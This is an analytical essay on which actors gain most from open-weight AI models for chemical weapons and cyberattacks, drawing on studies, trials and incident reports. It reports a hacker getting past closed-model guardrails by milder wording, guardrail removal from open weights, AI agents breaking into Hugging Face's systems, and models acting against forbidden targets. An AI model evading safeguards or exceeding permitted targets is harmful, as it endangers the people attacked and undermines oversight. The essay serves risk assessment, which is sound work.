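Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, had most of the advantages a terrorist group could want. It had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and years to work. It recruited scientists from good universities and built its own facilities. In March 1995 its members released a chemical weapon on crowded underground trains in Tokyo, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

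The cult had hoped the attack would kill far more people. Its chemists knew what they were trying to make but struggled to produce it at the quality and scale they wanted, and the cult never found an effective way to use it. The group mainly lacked practical skill, which its money and its members' degrees had not fully provided.

A language model would have duplicated much of what Aum's chemists already knew. It might have helped them more with diagnosing faults, because they had a laboratory where they could test its suggestions. A similar group today could gain something from a good open-weight model and use it without a company noticing. Nobody can say whether a model's help would have removed the cult's main difficulties or only saved its chemists some time.

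Aum is only one case, but later groups had similar trouble. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and other unconventional weapons and, according to Glazzard and colleagues, has yet to show a serious capability. Islamic State controlled territory where millions of people lived and used chemical weapons, but they were crude and killed few people compared with its conventional weapons.

### States with weapons programmes

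A government that already has a chemical weapons programme has solved most of the problems that defeated Aum. It employs experienced specialists who know things that no public training text contains, and it has secret records of earlier work, proper facilities, military suppliers and places to test. It can consult its specialists instead of an open-weight model and would probably succeed without one, so a model offers it little uplift.

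The same is true of conventional explosives, which armies and arms manufacturers have mass-produced for more than a century. A state might use an open model on a network with no outside connection to search technical papers, translate documents or write reports. That would save its staff some time, but office software has done the same for decades.

A state that wanted to start a chemical weapons programme could gain more, especially if it had few trained chemists. It would still need to build facilities, buy equipment that other governments watch for, and hide the work from inspectors and foreign intelligence services. ABC News, citing a September 2026 disclosure by Anthropic, reported that users in Yemen tried and failed to get help building missiles from one of the company's closed models. A government could avoid that kind of disclosure by running an open model privately.

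## Whether open models help individuals or well-resourced groups more

A state with an established weapons programme gains little from an open-weight model, while a beginner could gain far more but may not be able to use the model's help. People can therefore use the same facts to argue either that open models mainly help individuals or that they mainly help well-resourced groups. Others argue that defenders gain as much as attackers.

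Each argument concerns uplift, and the actor with the greatest uplift doesn't necessarily add the most harm.

### The argument that individuals gain most

One argument is that open models help individuals more, because people acting alone fail mainly for lack of expertise. A model can supply that expertise, and anyone can obtain an open one. Organised groups and states already employ experts, so they gain less from the same help.

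A study of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) supports the claim that a model can supply expertise. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to analyse, with AI help on one of them. The AI raised the novices' rate of comprehension by about 98%, to the experts' level, while the experts hardly improved. But the novices already had some relevant experience. The researchers looked for people who had used language models for this work, and some of the students among the novices had taken courses in malware analysis. Understanding a program is also only one part of attacking it.

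The main objection is that novices can't judge a model's answers. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 people through a 24-hour hacking contest at a university, where they could use several Claude models. Most had said beforehand that they wanted to understand a command before running it, but they rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's suggested commands and typically reported the result back within 23 seconds.

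Running the AI's commands without reading them was not much of a problem when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, participants who knew little about hacking kept pursuing an approach that could not work. Some repeatedly asked for the whole solution, which succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks overall. Among people with no experience of either hacking or AI, 85% solved at most one challenge.

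Among people who knew little about hacking, those with more AI experience did much better, and 64% reached middling or high scores. This suggests that skill with AI can partly replace skill at hacking. However, the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so these people were not new to security.

A novice can avoid some of these mistakes by letting the model work alone. Tang and colleagues ran AI agents on the same challenges, and the best one would have come second in the contest, for about $95. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models beat experts on several tests but often did worse than the models alone. The objection about judgement is therefore weaker for work that an agent can do from start to finish, although a novice still has to notice when the agent wrongly reports success.

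Another objection is that individuals can privately run only the smaller models, which can be much less useful. With the same surrounding software, the best agent in the contest scored 4,900 points using Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 1,100 using Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model. But small open models keep improving, so this limit may delay individuals' gains rather than prevent them.

Individuals lack more than expertise. Physical work also requires hands-on skill, equipment and materials. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports Active Site's laboratory trial in full, novices with models started tasks more readily and got further through the procedures than those without. They were no more likely to complete the main set of tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial could easily have missed a difference. Some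 participants hardly used the models, so more practised users might have gained more.

Most of this evidence concerns AI in general, and much of it comes from closed models. In the contest logs, people with little experience of AI accounted for 91% of the cases in which guardrails blocked a request, often because they had worded it badly. Open weights might therefore help inexperienced individuals, because a model can be modified to remove the guardrails that mainly hinder them.

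The safeguards on closed models may be only a small obstacle. Uren reports that closed models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions with the Ethiopian hacker, and that he got past them every time by using milder wording.

### The argument that well-resourced groups gain most

The opposing argument is that a model is most useful to a group that can run the largest versions, adapt them to its own purposes and check their output. Few individuals can do all three.

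The hardware barrier supports the first part of this argument, at least for private use. Tse and colleagues add that the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards intact and what it can do without them is bigger for larger models. A group that can alter the largest models therefore has more to gain from removing refusals. But it may share this advantage by selling access to the modified model.

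There is little evidence that adapting a model helps. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking, the model hardly improved. A state agency might do better by training on secret records of its own operations, which OpenAI didn't have, but no public test has measured how much those records would help.

Being able to check a model's output is probably a more reliable advantage. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of the 411 possible security findings from people using a DeepSeek model, and about a fifth of the 139 from people working without AI. The model's users still reported 2.7 times as many valid findings, but they also reported more false ones, which an attacker without expertise might waste time on.

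The trial also shows how a person's judgement can change the result. When the model reported that it had run out of ways to attack, one participant told it to keep looking, and it went on to reach the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. These two cases can't show how much expertise matters, since a persistent novice might also have told the model to continue.

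Expertise may matter more when the model misses a route into the network. Of the 13 people who reached the internal network with the model's help, 12 first broke in through the same application. Two people without the model got in through a network gateway, which nobody using the model managed to do. A group with its own experts could try both routes, while a novice would probably depend on the one the model tended to suggest. Defenders might also find it easier to anticipate attackers who all use the same model.

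Well-resourced groups already have experts, specialised tools and access to closed models, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they gain most from open ones. The experts whom Basque and colleagues studied gained almost nothing from AI, and it sometimes misled them about security flaws. A group with money can buy access to closed models through a front company, so open weights may give it only more secrecy and more dependable access.

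Experts who would succeed without a model can still benefit from one if they want to attack more often, because it can handle routine work on many targets at once. In the risk models by Murray and colleagues, AI greatly increased the number of successful attacks a ransomware group made on small companies each year, but only modestly increased the number on large ones. These largely simulated estimates suggest that an organised group could gain a good deal without becoming able to defeat stronger defences.

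### The view that skilled users benefit first

Expert users are not always well funded, but Uren argues in the security newsletter *Seriously Risky Business* that they already benefit from open-weight models, even though attackers can't simply tell such a model to run a whole campaign. He points to security researchers who are getting better at finding software flaws with open models, including models less capable than the best closed ones. An expert can choose a promising part of a program to examine, correct the model's mistakes and recognise when the model has found a real flaw.

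On this view, a skilled individual with a good computer may gain more from an open model than a wealthy criminal group that lacks expertise. The group could hire an expert, but it would then be paying for the skill that makes the model useful.

A survey by Yu and colleagues supports Uren's view that models still need experienced users. They questioned 167 people who had done penetration testing, and 87% of those who used language models for it said they still had to intervene, most often at important decisions. Nearly all the answers came from internet addresses in mainland China, and the respondents may have wanted to believe that their skills were still necessary.

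The survey also suggests that attackers may need to supervise models less than legitimate testers do. Even if models could do all the technical work, 85% of respondents would keep a person involved, most often to control risk and keep the model within agreed limits. A criminal who doesn't care what gets damaged has less reason to do this. But on a real network, an unsupervised model might still alert defenders through unnecessary activity. In the trial, people using the model took 505 actions against forbidden targets, compared with eight by people working without it, though four participants accounted for most of the 505.

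Uren's own example of the Ethiopian hacker counts against the idea that only skilled users benefit, because the man succeeded with little skill. However, he used closed models.

Uren also wrote in June 2026, and by December Kimi K3.1 Pro had completed attacks on simulated networks without human help. This suggests that skilled users' advantage could be temporary. They benefit first because they can correct model mistakes that others can't, so their advantage should shrink as models make fewer mistakes.

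### The argument that defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can download the same models as attackers, and much of the two groups' work is similar, since both look for flaws and study how attacks work. Defenders can also see what closed models can do months before open models catch up. If they use the models and this lead time well, their gains could offset the attackers'.

The best-known case of guardrails blocking defenders came after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team first sent this material to leading closed models, whose guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The guardrails could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

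The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to work out the order of events, identify the passwords and other credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The team said this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on the company's machines, the team also didn't have to send stolen credentials to another company. Fortune (2026) reported that the open model also helped detect the attack, but Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the later analysis and doesn't name the model that helped with detection.

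This is good evidence that an open model can help a defender when closed ones refuse, but weaker evidence that defenders gain as much as attackers. OpenAI's own models carried out the intrusion during an internal test with their safety filters off, so the attack did not benefit from open weights. Hugging Face also had skilled staff, powerful hardware and a business built on open models. It said the experience was not an argument against guardrails on closed services, and advised defenders to choose and test a model they could run themselves before they needed it.

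Siddharth Yadav, of the think tank ORF Middle East, argues that most countries and companies will have to build their defences on open models because American developers offer their best hacking models only to a few hundred approved organisations. Anthropic's programme had about 150 members. Hugging Face was not one of them when the attack happened, and a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta is even less likely to be admitted.

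His point about access is persuasive, but wider access alone doesn't mean both sides gain equally. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to the technology news site Forkast, which is far too many for an ordinary office computer to run. A small hospital could rent the computing power, but it would still need someone who knew what to ask the model, and it would lose some of the privacy that made the model attractive to Hugging Face.

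The capability gap gives defenders warning as well as tools. Open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, which AISI calls "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. People without that access can also benefit, since a software company that finds a flaw early can publish a fix that protects every customer who installs it.

Many customers install security fixes late, so they may still be vulnerable when open models catch up with closed ones. Suppose researchers use a closed model to find a software flaw in January, and an open model can exploit it by June. A technology company that fixes its systems in March is safe from that attack, but a hospital that can't replace an old system until December is exposed for six months. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, argues that reporting flaws and fixing them weeks or months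 later is too slow to counter AI that can take thousands of actions in succession.

The benefit may therefore go mostly to organisations that were already well defended. Weaker organisations would be worse off if attackers turned to them because the stronger ones had become too difficult to attack. Small hospitals, schools and local governments could lose even if defenders gained as much as attackers on average. Tse and colleagues accept that open release can strengthen a society's defences, but say the result depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers gain new abilities.

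### Why cyberattacks and chemistry give different answers

An attacker can copy software and let it run without supervision, so one person's success can help many others. Suppose 100 novices each have a 5% chance of using a model to build a working hacking tool, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is more than 99%, and anyone who succeeds can send the tool to the rest.

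If 100 people each have a 5% chance of completing a difficult piece of hands-on chemistry, about five of them will probably succeed. Their success does little for the others, who can use their written advice but still have to do the practical work themselves.

In cyberattacks, a skilled individual or an organised group may benefit first, then pass the benefit on to novices by publishing a tool or selling a service. This can happen within days, so arguments that only experts or only novices gain are less useful for understanding hacking than they first appear.

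In chemistry, trained people or groups who have a laboratory but lack the right specialist knowledge may gain the most from open models. They can act on a model's suggestions, see what went wrong and ask again. A complete novice can't carry out much of the advice, and a state with an established programme doesn't need it. Nobody has published a trial that tests this, but it fits AISI's finding that leading models are better than experts at working out why an experiment failed.

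Many cyberattacks include work that is hard to automate, such as collecting a ransom without being caught. Hacking tools also go out of date, because a patch to the targeted software can make every copy of a tool useless against updated systems. Chemical knowledge lasts longer, so a model released this year could still give useful chemistry advice in ten years, when much of its information about particular software flaws would be obsolete.

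Defenders can use an open model to find flaws in their own software, then distribute the fix widely. There is no similar fix for dangerous chemistry. Protection there depends mainly on material controls, alert suppliers and police work, which an open model seems likely to improve less than it improves software security. The argument that defenders gain as much as attackers therefore applies mainly to cyberattacks.

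### Observations that would test the arguments

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could collect. The following results would make each argument more or less convincing.

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals gain most | Complete novices improve more than experts when both use a modified open model | Novices with the model fail about as often as novices without it |
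| Well-resourced groups gain most | Groups that adapt large open models succeed against targets that had defeated them before | Adapted models do no better than the published ones, or the groups do equally well with closed models |
| Skilled users benefit first | Experts achieve much more with a model than it achieves alone | Novices who leave the work to an agent do as well as experts who direct one |
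| Defenders gain as much as attackers | After a strong open model appears, small organisations fix flaws faster and suffer no more break-ins | Break-ins fall at well-defended companies but rise at hospitals, schools and small firms |

Counting successful attacks would not be enough to test any of these arguments. If novices carried out more of them after a release, it might be because more novices were trying, with no better chance of success. Researchers would also need to know about failed attempts, which attackers rarely report.

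A controlled trial could test the claims about both individuals and skilled users if it included complete novices and experts, and compared a modified open model with a closed one and with ordinary tools. Among trials of open-weight models, the one by Yu and colleagues came closest to this design, but it had no complete novices. Only two of its 40 participants were in the lowest of four experience grades, and both had done practical penetration testing.
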